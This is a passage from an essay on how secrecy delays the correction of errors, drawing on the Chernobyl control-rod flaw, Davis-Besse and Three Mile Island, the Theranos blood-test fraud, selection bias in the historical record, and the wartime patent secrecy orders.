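4. The absorbing part reached the lower core only later. Full insertion took 18 seconds, because the rods had to push through water in narrow channels.

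The core was so large that its top and bottom could behave almost like separate reactors. If most of the neutrons were near the bottom, the reactivity gained there could outweigh the reactivity lost at the top. The danger also depended on how many rods the operators had fully raised. A rod already well inside the core had no water beneath its graphite, so lowering it further slowed the reaction immediately.

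Operators tracked a margin, the equivalent number of control rods still in the core. A 1991 Soviet commission report, reprinted by the IAEA, cites calculations made after the accident. With a margin of about 30 rods, an emergency shutdown strongly slowed the reaction. With 15, it had much less effect in the first six seconds, and with seven, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

Extra power boiled more of the cooling water into steam, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the power rose further. Engineers measure such effects on the chain reaction in units of β, and an increase of 1β is enough to make the power run away within a fraction of a second. The designers had calculated that losing all the cooling water would add 2β at first but then shut the reactor down. Calculations from 1980 onward showed an increase of 5β and no shutdown.

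The operating rules required an immediate shutdown if the margin fell to 15 rods. Operators thought this limit was meant to help them spread the power evenly through the core. Nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

### From the first warnings to the explosion

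The reactor had shown signs of instability long before anyone measured the positive scram effect. In November 1975, an accident at the Leningrad plant destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but the Soviet commission doubted this because experts who met in 1976 had called for more work on the shutdown system. The Kurchatov Institute wanted to add a second, faster shutdown system, but the RBMKs got it only after Chernobyl. The people running the other plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

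The table shows how far the fault got through the four stages from detection to correction:

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | Leningrad accident | Symptom only |
| February 1977 | NIKIET proposes a way to offset the effect | Possible detection |
| November–December 1983 | Start-up tests show the effect at Ignalina and Chernobyl | Detection |
| 23 December 1983 | The Kurchatov Institute warns of the danger | Reporting |
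| 2 February 1984 | NIKIET writes to plant directors | Reporting |
| 26 April 1986 | Chernobyl Unit 4 explodes | Still uncorrected |
| By early June 1986 | Officials announce changes to the reactors | Correction begins |
| Autumn 1987 | Soviet experts admit the effect abroad | Public acceptance |

Chernobyl Unit 4 was one of the reactors tested in late 1983. In its letter, the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown at half power might speed up the reaction, and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Its experts and the teams in charge of the tests wanted better control rods and, until these were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise.

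The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation of NIKIET's letter of 2 February 1984. Y. M. Cherkashov, the institute's deputy head, signed the letter on NIKIET letterhead, although the website's introduction credits it to operators at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The mailing list includes the directors of four RBMK plants, among them Viktor Brukhanov of Chernobyl. The list identifies the institutes only by post-box numbers, which Soviet officials used to hide military and nuclear organisations.

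The letter calls the effect "a known phenomenon" and correctly explains how the water beneath the graphite causes it. It then gives reasons not to worry. The largest increase in reactivity the testers had measured when lowering the 24 emergency rods was only 0.03β. When they dropped every rod, including those already partly inserted, they saw no increase at all. The partly inserted rods slowed the reaction enough to offset the effect.

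That reassurance was valid only while enough rods were partly inserted. NIKIET recommended that operators fully raise no more than 150 of an RBMK's rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. It also proposed several permanent solutions, including lengthening the joint between the rod and the graphite and shortening the core by one metre.

Nobody imposed the limit on raised rods, and "apparently the matter was forgotten", according to the IAEA's advisers. The limit might not have been enough. The Soviet commission later worked out that operators could have obeyed it and still reduced their margin to between three and five rods.

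Another chance to fix the flaw came in December 1984, when a Soviet council approved measures to bring the older reactors closer to the safety standards. But the experts who prepared the measures had ignored some of the features that later contributed to the accident.

On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had dropped unexpectedly, and they could restore it only to 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons investigators never established, and the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

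An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International defends the staff, arguing that any scram at that point would have caused the explosion. But it admits that the operators made a mistake in letting the margin fall below 15 rods.

Within six weeks of the accident, officials announced their main technical changes. One was to keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which removed most of the water beneath the graphite. Soviet engineers later replaced the rods and cut the full insertion time to 12 seconds. They also installed a separate system that could act within 2.5 seconds. Proposals for most of these improvements had existed for years, so a lack of ideas did not cause the long delay.

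### The account the Soviet Union gave abroad

In August 1986, Soviet scientists presented their explanation of the Chernobyl accident at an international meeting in Vienna. They blamed an extremely improbable series of rule violations by the operators and left out the positive scram effect. Reports to the Soviet government had identified some of the reactor's design defects by early June.

The IAEA's safety advisers based their first report, INSAG-1, largely on what they heard in Vienna, so in effect the reactor's designers supplied most of the evidence about their own mistake. The advisers found the Soviet account plausible and did not try to develop alternatives, though they warned that some details would probably prove wrong. They had no evidence to check whether the operators' instructions suited the reactor.

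The Soviet delegation had provided data on the position of the rods and the distribution of power just before the explosion. In late 1986, some outside analysts found that steam alone could hardly account for such a rapid surge. Some Western researchers publicly suggested the positive scram effect as another cause, and their calculations showed that it could produce a surge like the one in the Soviet account.

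The Kurchatov Institute had reached the same explanation. A report it approved after the Vienna meeting concluded that only the rods' graphite sections could account for the available data. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect abroad at a Vienna conference in autumn 1987, although their paper there still supported the official explanation.

The advisers revised their verdict in November 1992, in INSAG-7. They now put more weight on the reactor's design and withdrew several charges against the operators. For example, no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight main pumps. The advisers still thought the staff had shown poor judgement, especially in changing the test on the spot.

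The correction to INSAG-1 therefore took more than six years. Once outsiders had some data, they needed only a few months to suggest the missing cause, but they also had the clue that the reactor had exploded. Before the accident they had no such clue, and they lacked the data because the open literature contained only incomplete information about the reactor's design.

### Was secrecy the cause?

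Soviet scientists found the flaw despite the secrecy and told the people who could repair it. NIKIET had the authority to propose new control rods, and the plant directors were on its mailing list. In the German graphite case, by contrast, Bothe apparently never heard about the boron.

The designers, however, underestimated the danger. The Soviet commission concluded that the designers knew about the flaw but had not calculated its possible consequences. Their computers were outdated, and good three-dimensional models of the reactor became available only shortly before the accident. The reassuring tests did not show what would happen if operators raised nearly all the rods, and a larger group of critics might have asked about this.

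The IAEA's advisers thought an independent safety review would surely have exposed the design faults. Such a review could have been secret, like the Skipjack panel's, but the reviewers would have needed the authority to demand repairs. Until 1984, the committee supervising nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. It approved the second group of reactors at Chernobyl even though they broke several of its own safety rules.

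Secrecy did more harm by keeping operators ignorant. If they had known that a low reactivity margin could make the shutdown system raise the reactor's power, they might have abandoned the test. The article in Nuclear Engineering International suggests a motive for the silence: if the designers had revealed this behaviour, operators "would have been rather difficult to find". This is a bitter guess by a writer defending the plant's staff, but the Soviet commission agreed that the operators did not know about the behaviour.

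We can't tell from the letter how this happened. NIKIET's letter to Chernobyl's director described a minor effect with solutions under way, so even a director who read it carefully might have seen no reason to alarm the control room. It also did not explain that a scram could destroy the reactor, because NIKIET apparently did not expect that.

The desire to keep producing electricity also contributed. In its design documents, NIKIET rejected the usual rapid shutdown for most emergencies because the plants supplied so much of the power on their grids. According to the Soviet commission, bonuses and penalties encouraged plant staff to put production before safety. Money is a less convincing reason for ignoring the limit on raised rods, since the limit required only a change to the operating instructions.

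Representatives of the Kurchatov Institute later said that years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced some Soviet experts that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. The designers also hid the reason for the most important limit, so operators could not see why they must never break it.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A similar failure occurred in the United States, where the nuclear industry was much more open. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the plant was still gradually increasing its power for the first time, and its reactor was nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors.

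The stuck valve let cooling water escape. The operators judged how much water was in the system from the level in a tank called the pressurizer, but steam forming elsewhere pushed water into this tank, so the level rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators had been trained to keep the tank from filling up, so they reduced the emergency cooling, though those at Davis-Besse found the leak in time.

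Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, Kelly and Bert Dunn, recognised the danger. According to Dunn's deposition, released by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kelly wrote a memo about it on 1 November 1977, less than six weeks after the incident. In February 1978 Dunn urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it did not pass his warning on to the plants. An engineer at another utility raised a similar concern that April and waited nine months for a reply. Some NRC staff also knew that the water level could mislead operators.

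On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. A control-room light showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators again cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, records no deaths or injuries and puts the cost at $973 million.

Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* includes a first-person account by someone who worked out from television reports that the valve at Three Mile Island had stuck open. The writer could not believe that the staff there had not known about Davis-Besse. Their plant's training department held one two-hour class a year on incidents elsewhere.

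The American warning went unheeded for almost seventeen months after Kelly's memo, and the Soviet one for almost two and a half years after the 1983 tests. An accident ended the delay in both cases, and nobody knows how long either fault would otherwise have lasted, so the difference does not show that the American system was faster.

The comparison shows that a known fault can persist without state secrecy. But it is not a clean test of openness, because the most useful analysis was inside a private company. In its *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980), the NRC accused Babcock & Wilcox of not fully complying with NRC rules, one of which required suppliers to have procedures for evaluating faults or informing their customers.

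Openness made a clearer difference after the Three Mile Island accident. By July 1979 newspapers had reported that Babcock & Wilcox's internal analyses might have prevented the accident or made it less serious, according to the NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. A presidential commission took sworn testimony from the engineers and published its report in October, seven months after the accident. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union took about seventeen months to acknowledge the positive scram effect abroad.

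### Confidential reviews between American plants

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Later in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its review teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, watch how a plant works, question its employees and give their findings to its managers in confidence. INPO also circulates lessons from incidents, so a warning like Dunn's should reach every plant that needs it.

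Supporters of the confidential reviews argue that people may admit more to fellow engineers than they would in a public report. This is plausible, since fear of embarrassment or a lawsuit can discourage people from reporting mistakes. But outsiders cannot easily test the claim, because they cannot compare the confidential findings with what the same staff would have said in public. A fall in accidents would not settle the question either, because American regulators and plants also changed their rules and training after Three Mile Island.

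INPO keeps its findings from the public but gives engineers from rival companies access to the plant, whereas Soviet secrecy kept the causes of the Leningrad accident even from people running the same type of reactor. Outsiders must still rely on the American industry's judgement, and a blind spot shared by all its engineers could go undetected however many visits they make.

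## How long did secrecy hide the failures of Theranos's blood tests?

Theranos was a Californian company that claimed it could run accurate medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It kept its technology secret, and investors once valued it at $9 billion. Some of its staff had warned that its machines were unreliable years before it began testing customers' blood in September 2013. Federal inspectors did not investigate until two years later.

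Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. *Startup Ethics* (McGinn, 2022) follows ten of its scientists and engineers, drawing heavily on journalist John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* and on reports of Holmes's trial. Outsiders knew much less than these employees. In *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) describes searching PubMed for Theranos in January 2015 and finding only two articles by its employees, both unrelated to his question. He uses "stealth research" to mean biomedical work that companies promote in the media but do not publish in peer-reviewed journals.

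| Date | Event | Time since customer testing began |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Holmes founds the company | About 10 years before |
| June 2008 | An engineer leaves after repeatedly reporting an unreliable machine | 5 years before |
| September 2013 | The pharmacy chain Walgreens opens its first Theranos testing centre | 0 |
| April 2014 | A laboratory worker resigns after reporting failed quality checks | 7 months |
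| January 2015 | Ioannidis finds no peer-reviewed evidence for the technology | 16 months |
| September 2015 | Federal inspectors arrive after a former employee complains | 24 months |
| October 2015 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports the problems | 25 months |
| July 2016 | The regulator bars Theranos from running a laboratory | 34 months |
| January and July 2022 | Juries convict Holmes and her deputy | More than 8 years |

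The ban came 34 months after customer testing began, which is close to the average time journals take to retract a biomedical paper and shorter than the average for a fraudulent one. The engineer's complaints of 2008 were about an earlier version of the machine. If they count as detection of the same fault, which is debatable, the fault persisted for more than eight years after he found it.

Before the ban, Theranos voided tens of thousands of test results while trying to satisfy the regulator. Voiding them could not undo medical decisions that doctors or patients had already based on them. In Arizona alone, 75,217 customers later recovered $4.65 million in fees.

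### What the staff saw

Holmes wanted a desktop machine that would test a small cartridge of blood automatically. The version she hoped to use, the miniLab, was supposed to run all four main types of blood test. It was still unreliable when the Walgreens centres opened, so Holmes and Ramesh Balwani, her chief operating officer, decided to test customers' blood on an older machine, the Edison. The Edison could run only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a particular substance.

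Staff can check a machine like this without knowing how it works. McGinn describes problems with all the main checks:

- Accuracy: staff run a sample with a known value, and the result should fall within two standard deviations of it. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, saw an Edison fail this check twice before a patient's vitamin D test. A colleague deleted two data points as outliers, then tested the patient's blood and sent out the result.
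- Consistency: repeated tests of the same sample should vary by less than 10 percent. Tyler Shultz, who worked on immunoassays, found that Theranos claimed to meet this limit in cases where its own data showed that it did not.
- Comparison with other laboratories: three times a year, an outside agency sends laboratories samples to test and compares their answers. Theranos tested some of these samples both on the Edison and on machines it had bought from other companies. The results differed substantially, but it reported only those from the bought machines.

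If a machine works properly and its errors follow a bell curve, it will fail the accuracy check about once in twenty tries, and twice in a row only about once in 400. So two failures in a row are a good reason to stop using it. Cheung later testified that staff often deleted outliers to get past a failed check and that Theranos had no definition of an outlier. Almost any machine will pass if staff can delete whichever points they like.

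Theranos also undermined the comparison with other laboratories by reporting results only from machines it had bought. The agency was therefore checking machines that worked, not the Edison, which Theranos often used for patients.

Shultz found one of the clearest faults in a syphilis test. The Edison detected 65 percent of the infected samples on its first run and 80 percent on its second, but the company claimed 95 percent in its report. At the first run's rate, the test would miss 35 of every 100 infected patients, while a doctor relying on the report would expect it to miss five.

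Other employees had noticed problems much earlier. Ian Gibbons, a biochemist who led or co-led the chemistry group from 2005 to 2010, found that tests were rarely as accurate inside the machine as on the laboratory bench. Aaron Moore, the engineer in the timeline, noticed that the chemists and engineers each tested their own parts of the system but nobody tested the whole. Theranos was planning for terminally ill cancer patients to use the machine at home in a trial for the drug company Pfizer, so Moore tried it out informally. He concluded that older patients could not be expected to use it every day without making mistakes.

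Adam Rosendorff, who directed the clinical laboratory from April 2013 and was legally responsible for its results, testified that managers stopped showing even him its quality-control data.

### Why the warnings stayed inside

Employees were quick to detect the failures and raise them inside the company. Eight of the ten employees McGinn describes took their concerns to managers, usually Holmes or Balwani. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed the development of the tests, told Holmes before the Walgreens launch that the Edison was not ready. Gangakhedkar testified that Holmes replied that she had promised to deliver and didn't have much choice.

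Other managers replied less politely. When Moore kept complaining, his boss told him to find somewhere he could be "a big fish in a small pond". Balwani asked Cheung whether she wanted to work there. Eight of the ten critics eventually resigned and Balwani fired another, but the company kept using the Edison.

Shultz sought an outside opinion while he still worked at Theranos. He described its handling of the comparison samples to a New York State health official, using a false name and not identifying the company. The official called it a form of cheating. That confirmed Shultz's judgement, but the official could not inspect the company without knowing which one it was.

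Cheung signed a confidentiality agreement when she resigned in April 2014. Such agreements can protect a company's legitimate trade secrets, but they make it risky for a former employee to describe a fault, because the evidence is usually confidential. In June 2015 Theranos threatened to sue her for talking to Carreyrou, who was preparing his report for *The Wall Street Journal*. It also threatened Shultz, whose parents spent heavily on legal help.

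These threats did not silence either of them. Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories, and its inspectors made a surprise visit that September and found many violations. The agency could evidently act quickly once it knew what to look for, so most of the two-year delay came before anyone gave it a detailed complaint.

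It is hard to say how much of that delay the confidentiality agreement caused. Seventeen months passed between Cheung's resignation and the inspection, but she may have had other reasons to wait, and the threat to sue came only in the last few months. The ten cases are also weak evidence of how often such threats work, because McGinn chose these people for having behaved responsibly, and employees who kept quiet would not be among them.

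### Critics who had no data

Ioannidis had identified a lack of evidence but could not say which tests were wrong, because he had no results to examine. BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos’ Research* reports that another critic, Eleftherios Diamandis, published his doubts several months later. Diamandis, who ran clinical biochemistry at a Toronto hospital, questioned whether the company's service was faster, cheaper or less painful. He also noted the lack of peer-reviewed research.

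Theranos's lawyers tried to persuade Ioannidis to recant or soften his criticism, according to The Stanford Daily. They argued that the company was obtaining approval from the Food and Drug Administration. He refused, but without the data he could only repeat that nobody had shown the tests worked.

Ioannidis later claimed that peer review would have made the problems clear early. He told MedCity News (*Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*, 2019) that investors could not be relied on to spot them, because even those with medical degrees may not understand a specialised technology. But a company that deleted failed checks could also have left them out of a paper, and reviewers rarely see the underlying data. Publication would have helped more if it had given other laboratories enough detail to repeat the tests.

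### Five days and sixty volunteers

Outsiders could check Theranos's results without the company's data, because anyone in Phoenix could buy a test. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) compared Theranos with Quest and LabCorp, the two largest testing companies in the United States. The researchers collected all their samples in five days, from 27 to 31 July 2015.

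Sixty healthy adults each gave blood four times within six and a half hours. Clinic staff took blood from a vein at the start and end, and divided it between Quest and LabCorp. In between, the volunteers went to two shops for Theranos finger pricks. They fasted and avoided exercise so that neither would distort the comparison. The labs ran 22 common measurements on each sample, including cholesterol and blood cell counts.

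| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results outside the normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Missing results | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

The odds of an abnormal result were 1.6 times as high at Theranos as at Quest and LabCorp. Theranos's cholesterol readings were also too low. At 200 milligrams per decilitre, which guidelines treat as a threshold, its readings were 9.3 percent lower than those of the other two companies, so a patient at that level would have been told it was about 181. Quest and LabCorp differed from each other by only 1.9 percent. Federal rules allow a total error of 10 percent, which left Theranos almost no room for random variation.

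Kidd and colleagues found that Theranos's results mostly agreed with those of the other companies, except on cholesterol. The three services differed significantly on 15 of the 22 measurements, so the established laboratories did not always match each other either. The researchers could not tell whether the finger prick, the handling of the blood or the machines had caused the differences.

The comparison also probably missed the worst faults. The Edison could run only immunoassays, and most of the 22 measurements were of other kinds, so Theranos must have used other machines for them. The volunteers did not take the syphilis, hepatitis C or vitamin D tests that worried Shultz and Cheung.

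Still, a modest experiment gave outsiders their first solid evidence of a problem. The researchers could test the product without knowing how it worked inside, much as Matt Blaze found the fault in the Clipper chip by testing a device. Someone could have done this soon after Theranos began selling tests, but Kidd and colleagues knew of no earlier independent evaluation in the peer-reviewed literature. By the time a journal published theirs in March 2016, the regulator had inspected the laboratory and the newspaper had made the problems public.

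### Fraud and honest error

Two juries found that the company's leaders had lied. One convicted Holmes of three counts of defrauding investors and one count of conspiring to do so. The other convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients. In 2025, an appeals court upheld the convictions and an order that the two repay $452 million (Duffy and Gold, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison*).

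This makes Theranos a poor guide to how quickly an honest secret laboratory would correct itself. Naval officials who blamed submarine crews for the Mark 14 torpedo's failures seem to have believed in their weapon, so better tests could change their minds. Holmes and Balwani were less likely to be persuaded by better evidence, because they were selling a product they had been told was unreliable. In an honest company, Gangakhedkar's warning might have postponed the launch.

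However, some of the problems did not depend on fraud. Separate teams failed to test the whole machine, and Diana Dupuy, a laboratory scientist, reported a poorly trained colleague whose sloppy work she thought was making results inaccurate. Honest companies also make mistakes like these, and many divide up information and ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements. If their managers wrongly dismiss a warning, those agreements can keep it from reaching anyone else.

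### Other companies that publish little

In a second paper, *Stealth research* (2019), Ioannidis worked with Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan to find out whether Theranos was an exception. They examined 47 health companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. Eighteen were still private start-ups, and the other 29 had "exited", usually by being acquired or going public.

The 18 start-ups had published 425 papers, 34 of them highly cited, and the exited companies had published 413, 47 of them highly cited, according to MedCity News. MedTech Dive reports that ten of the start-ups and twelve of the exited companies, almost half of the sample, had no highly cited papers.

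These figures show that investors will value a health company very highly even if it has published little influential research, but they don't show that its products fail. Citations measure attention rather than accuracy, and new papers have had little time to collect them. According to Vechnaya Molodost's *Fake startups*, Moderna had published only one significant paper, but it later made one of the main COVID-19 vaccines. According to The Stanford Daily, Acerta Pharma also had only one highly cited paper, and it turned out to have fabricated early data for its leukaemia drug.

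Racquel Bracken of the investment firm Venrock objected that the study's sample consisted mostly of technology companies, but Cahan replied that less than a third were in digital health. Nina Kjellson of Canaan Partners also objected, arguing that publication is only a small part of what keeps private research rigorous. Her argument is stronger for drug companies, which must show regulators clinical trial results before they can sell a drug. Theranos was able to sell tests to the public for two years before inspectors found out how it was running them.

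Companies also have little to gain from publishing. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of health start-ups that analyse people's voices, notes that publication takes time and money and has not been found to affect a company's valuation. Ioannidis thought a single well-documented paper could be enough to show that a company had something extraordinary, and he did not expect start-ups to become "publication factories".

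## How far can the historical record be trusted?

The known cases of secret research suffer from a selection effect, meaning they are not a fair sample of all cases. Much secret research never becomes public, and whether it does can depend on how well it went. Theranos, for example, became famous because it failed. If another company had kept an accurate blood test equally secret, inspectors would have had no reason to visit and its staff would not have testified before a jury.

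### How secret work becomes known

| Route to the public | Example | What it tends to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An agency chooses to disclose | GCHQ's public-key cryptography | Successes |
| An agency releases old files routinely | American records over 25 years old | Both, except what officials withhold or lose |
| Disaster | Chernobyl | Failures with visible effects |
| Leak | Theranos | Failures and misconduct |
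| Lawsuit | The *Reynolds* case, described below | Failures that harmed someone able to sue |
| Outsiders rediscover or take apart the work | Differential cryptanalysis, MIFARE Classic | Leads that have ended, and faults in things outsiders can obtain |

An agency that chooses which secrets to disclose can select those that make it look good. GCHQ itself announced its public-key discoveries in 1997, whereas senior NSA officials reportedly tried to block the release of a study of the Gulf of Tonkin intercepts.

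Routine releases are less selective because they depend mainly on a document's age. Galison reported that the American government had about 1.6 billion pages of historically valuable secret documents at least 25 years old, and that it had released 1.1 billion of them over two decades. Almost a third of the pages were still unreleased, and officials probably held back the more sensitive ones.

Some records no longer exist. According to *The Declassification Engine* (Connelly, 2023), the army's files on J. B. Rhine's dog experiments are gone, so nobody can say why it hired a parapsychologist. Most of the files on MKUltra, a CIA programme that gave drugs to unwitting people, are gone too. Agencies can also take documents back. Connelly cites a report by Matthew Aid on a secret American programme to reclassify historical documents.

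Disasters and lawsuits bring almost only failures to light, because successful work rarely leads to either. Even a lawsuit may leave a failure hidden for decades. In 1948 three civilians died when a military plane crashed on a test flight, and their widows sued the government. The government refused to hand over the accident report, claiming that this would expose military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report.

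The government declassified the report in the 1990s. It contained no such secrets but did contain evidence that the plane lacked standard safeguards, which probably contributed to the crash. The legal scholar Sudha Setty tells this story in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. In 2005 an appeals court nevertheless held that the government had not committed fraud on the court in the original case.

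People who work in secret often believe that the public hears mainly about their failures. President Kennedy told CIA staff in November 1961, seven months after their failed invasion of Cuba, "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted" (Kennedy, 1961, *Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*). He was there to praise them, and an agency can claim hidden successes whether or not it has any. But he was probably right that the public hears about leaks and disasters.

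Writers also filter the record by choosing which stories to tell. In his reply to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Wellerstein says he deliberately wrote little about the harm secrecy does because he thought other authors had already covered it more than enough. He often found in the archives that officials struggled with the same doubts about secrecy as their critics.

### How disclosure can create an illusion

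Suppose there are 100 secret programmes, half of them sound and half faulty. If 10 percent of the sound ones and 30 percent of the faulty ones become known, the public will hear of 5 successes and 15 failures. If the rates are the other way round, it will hear of 15 successes and 5 failures:

| | All programmes | Known if failures surface more easily | Known if successes surface more easily |
|---|---|---|---|
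| Sound | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Faulty | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Share that are faulty | 50% | 75% | 25% |

A historian who took the known cases at face value would conclude that secrecy ruins research in the first world and protects it from mistakes in the second, even though the programmes are the same in both. Collecting more cases would not help. With 1,000 programmes and the same rates of disclosure, 75 percent of the known cases would still be faulty in the first world and 25 percent in the second.

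Historians could correct the figures if they knew how often failures and successes surface. The ratio of failures to successes among known cases equals the true ratio multiplied by how much more often failures surface. Suppose the record contains 15 failures and 5 successes, a ratio of 3 to 1. If failures surface three times as often as successes, the true ratio is 1 to 1, and half the programmes are faulty. If failures surface ten times as often, the true ratio is 0.3 to 1, and only 23 percent are faulty. If successes surface three times as often as failures, the true ratio is 9 to 1, and 90 percent are faulty. Nobody knows these disclosure rates for secret research, so the same record fits very different conclusions.

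### Why the measured leads and delays are unreliable

Historians can measure a closed group's lead only if open researchers later make the same discovery and the group then shows that it got there first. The record therefore can't include discoveries that nobody outside has matched, which have the longest leads and which their owners have the most reason to keep quiet about.

Suppose an agency makes five discoveries in one year, and outsiders match them after 1, 3, 6, 16 and 50 years. Twenty years later, a historian can measure the agency's lead on only the first four, even if the agency is candid about every discovery that outsiders have matched. The average lead for those four is 6.5 years, but the average for all five is 15.2.

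The record also leaves out the times when the agency came second. If it lagged five years behind open researchers on five other problems, its average lead over all ten would be only 5.1 years. The four documented leads in cryptography are good evidence that closed groups can be ahead, but they don't show whether such groups usually are, or by how much.

The record of how long errors took to correct is similarly skewed towards long delays. When staff repair a fault within a week, there is little time for anyone to leak it and no disaster for journalists to investigate. Suppose a closed laboratory makes 100 errors and corrects 80 of them after one year and the other 20 after ten. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance each year of learning about each uncorrected error, they will hear of about four of the short-lived errors and eight of the long-lived ones. About two-thirds of the errors they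 know about will have lasted ten years, although only a fifth of all the errors did.

This makes closed groups look slower than they are. But the record also leaves out errors that nobody ever finds, and their absence makes closed groups look faster. We can use the dates of the RBMK flaw or the torpedo faults to work out how long those errors lasted, but an average of such cases would be a poor guide to how long a typical error lasts.

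A lack of known errors in recent secret work is weak evidence that such work has improved, because recent errors have had less time to surface. The public did not learn how analysts had handled the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin intercepts until 2005, 41 years later. If a similar mistake from 2010 takes as long to surface, the public will not learn of it until 2051. Wellerstein had to rely more on public sources as his history approached the present, because fewer internal documents were available.

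### Which cases survive this criticism?

Outsiders uncovered the designs of four secret ciphers used in phones, chip cards and police radios, and broke them. A researcher who spends a year on another secret cipher and finds no flaws has much less to publish, so secure ciphers could easily be missing from the record. Skipjack is an exception because the NSA released its full design, and outsiders attacked it without knowing whether it was secure.

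The competition for ciphers that can withstand quantum computers is much better evidence of how often designers' ciphers fail, because it began with a complete list of entries. Almost half of them later failed. Nobody can calculate the failure rate of secret ciphers without knowing how many there are.

The record of American nuclear weapons comes closer to a full count because it includes designs that had not gone wrong. Miller and colleagues reported that a third of all designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems.

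Open science has undetected errors too, but outsiders can check a random sample of published papers, which they can't do with secret reports. Comparisons between the two can also be unfair to either side if the examples are selective. A critic of secrecy could compare the worst secret programmes with the best open ones, and a defender could compare GCHQ's successes with lists of retracted papers.

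Selection effects matter less when a case is used only to show that something is possible. Chernobyl shows that experts don't always repair a dangerous fault once they know about it, and differential cryptanalysis shows that closed groups don't always trail open ones. A well-documented case can also show where a correction stalled. Neither use needs a fair sample of cases, but a claim about what closed communities usually do would need one.

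### How large is the hidden literature?

Galison based his estimate that the classified world is five to ten times larger than the open literature on three comparisons:

- Growth: officials made about 33 million classification decisions in 2001. At 10 pages each, that came to 330 million pages, or about 250 million after subtracting what they declassified. Harvard's libraries, whose growth he thought similar to that of the largest libraries anywhere, added about 60 million pages that year.
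- Holdings: 25 years at that rate would produce about 8 billion secret pages. If the rate had instead risen steadily from zero, the total would be 4 billion. The Library of Congress held about 7.5 billion pages.
- Contributors: people with security clearances outnumbered college professors by eight to one.

The first comparison gives a ratio of about four, which he rounded up to five, and the third gives eight. But the second suggests that the secret holdings were about the same size as the Library of Congress, or half as large. He also tried to check his estimate using costs. The government spent $5.5 billion on protecting secret documents in 2001, and the Energy Department's figures put the cost at about 30 cents per document. From this he inferred a total of 7.5 billion pages, but dividing $5.5 billion by 30 cents gives more than 18 billion documents.

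The estimate of growth depends heavily on the assumed length of a document. Galison used 10 pages, following the Energy Department, but in 1994 a government commission had estimated three. At three pages each, the 33 million decisions would have produced about 100 million pages, less than twice what Harvard added. Galison acknowledged that experts disagreed by several orders of magnitude about how much the government had classified since 1978.

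He also counted pages rather than findings. Most of the new documents repeat older secrets, and a page about a routine troop movement counts as much as a page about a discovery in physics. His estimate shows that the hidden record is large, but not how much of it is research or how much of that research is wrong.

The known cases of secret research may be misleading because chance has had little to do with which ones became known. A hidden literature ten times the size of the open one would not in itself make them misleading, since a pollster can describe a country by interviewing 1,000 people chosen at random.

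### The wartime patent orders

Patent secrecy orders gave economists a better way to study secrecy than collecting famous cases. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order that an invention be kept secret, and it later set penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, on inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used them to measure how secrecy affects later inventions.

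Officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading. Patents under secrecy orders eventually received 2.6 more citations from later patents than others of the same type and year, when the average was 4.6. Taken at face value, the difference would suggest that secrecy makes an invention more influential.

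Gross avoided the problem by using the end of the war. The Patent Office cancelled nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, regardless of when the inventor had applied. An invention from 1940 could therefore have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for less than a year. For each filing year from 1940 to 1945, Gross measured the gap in citations between secret and open patents of the same type, then looked at how the gap changed. If officials applied the same standard throughout the war, their preference for important inventions should have affected every year equally.

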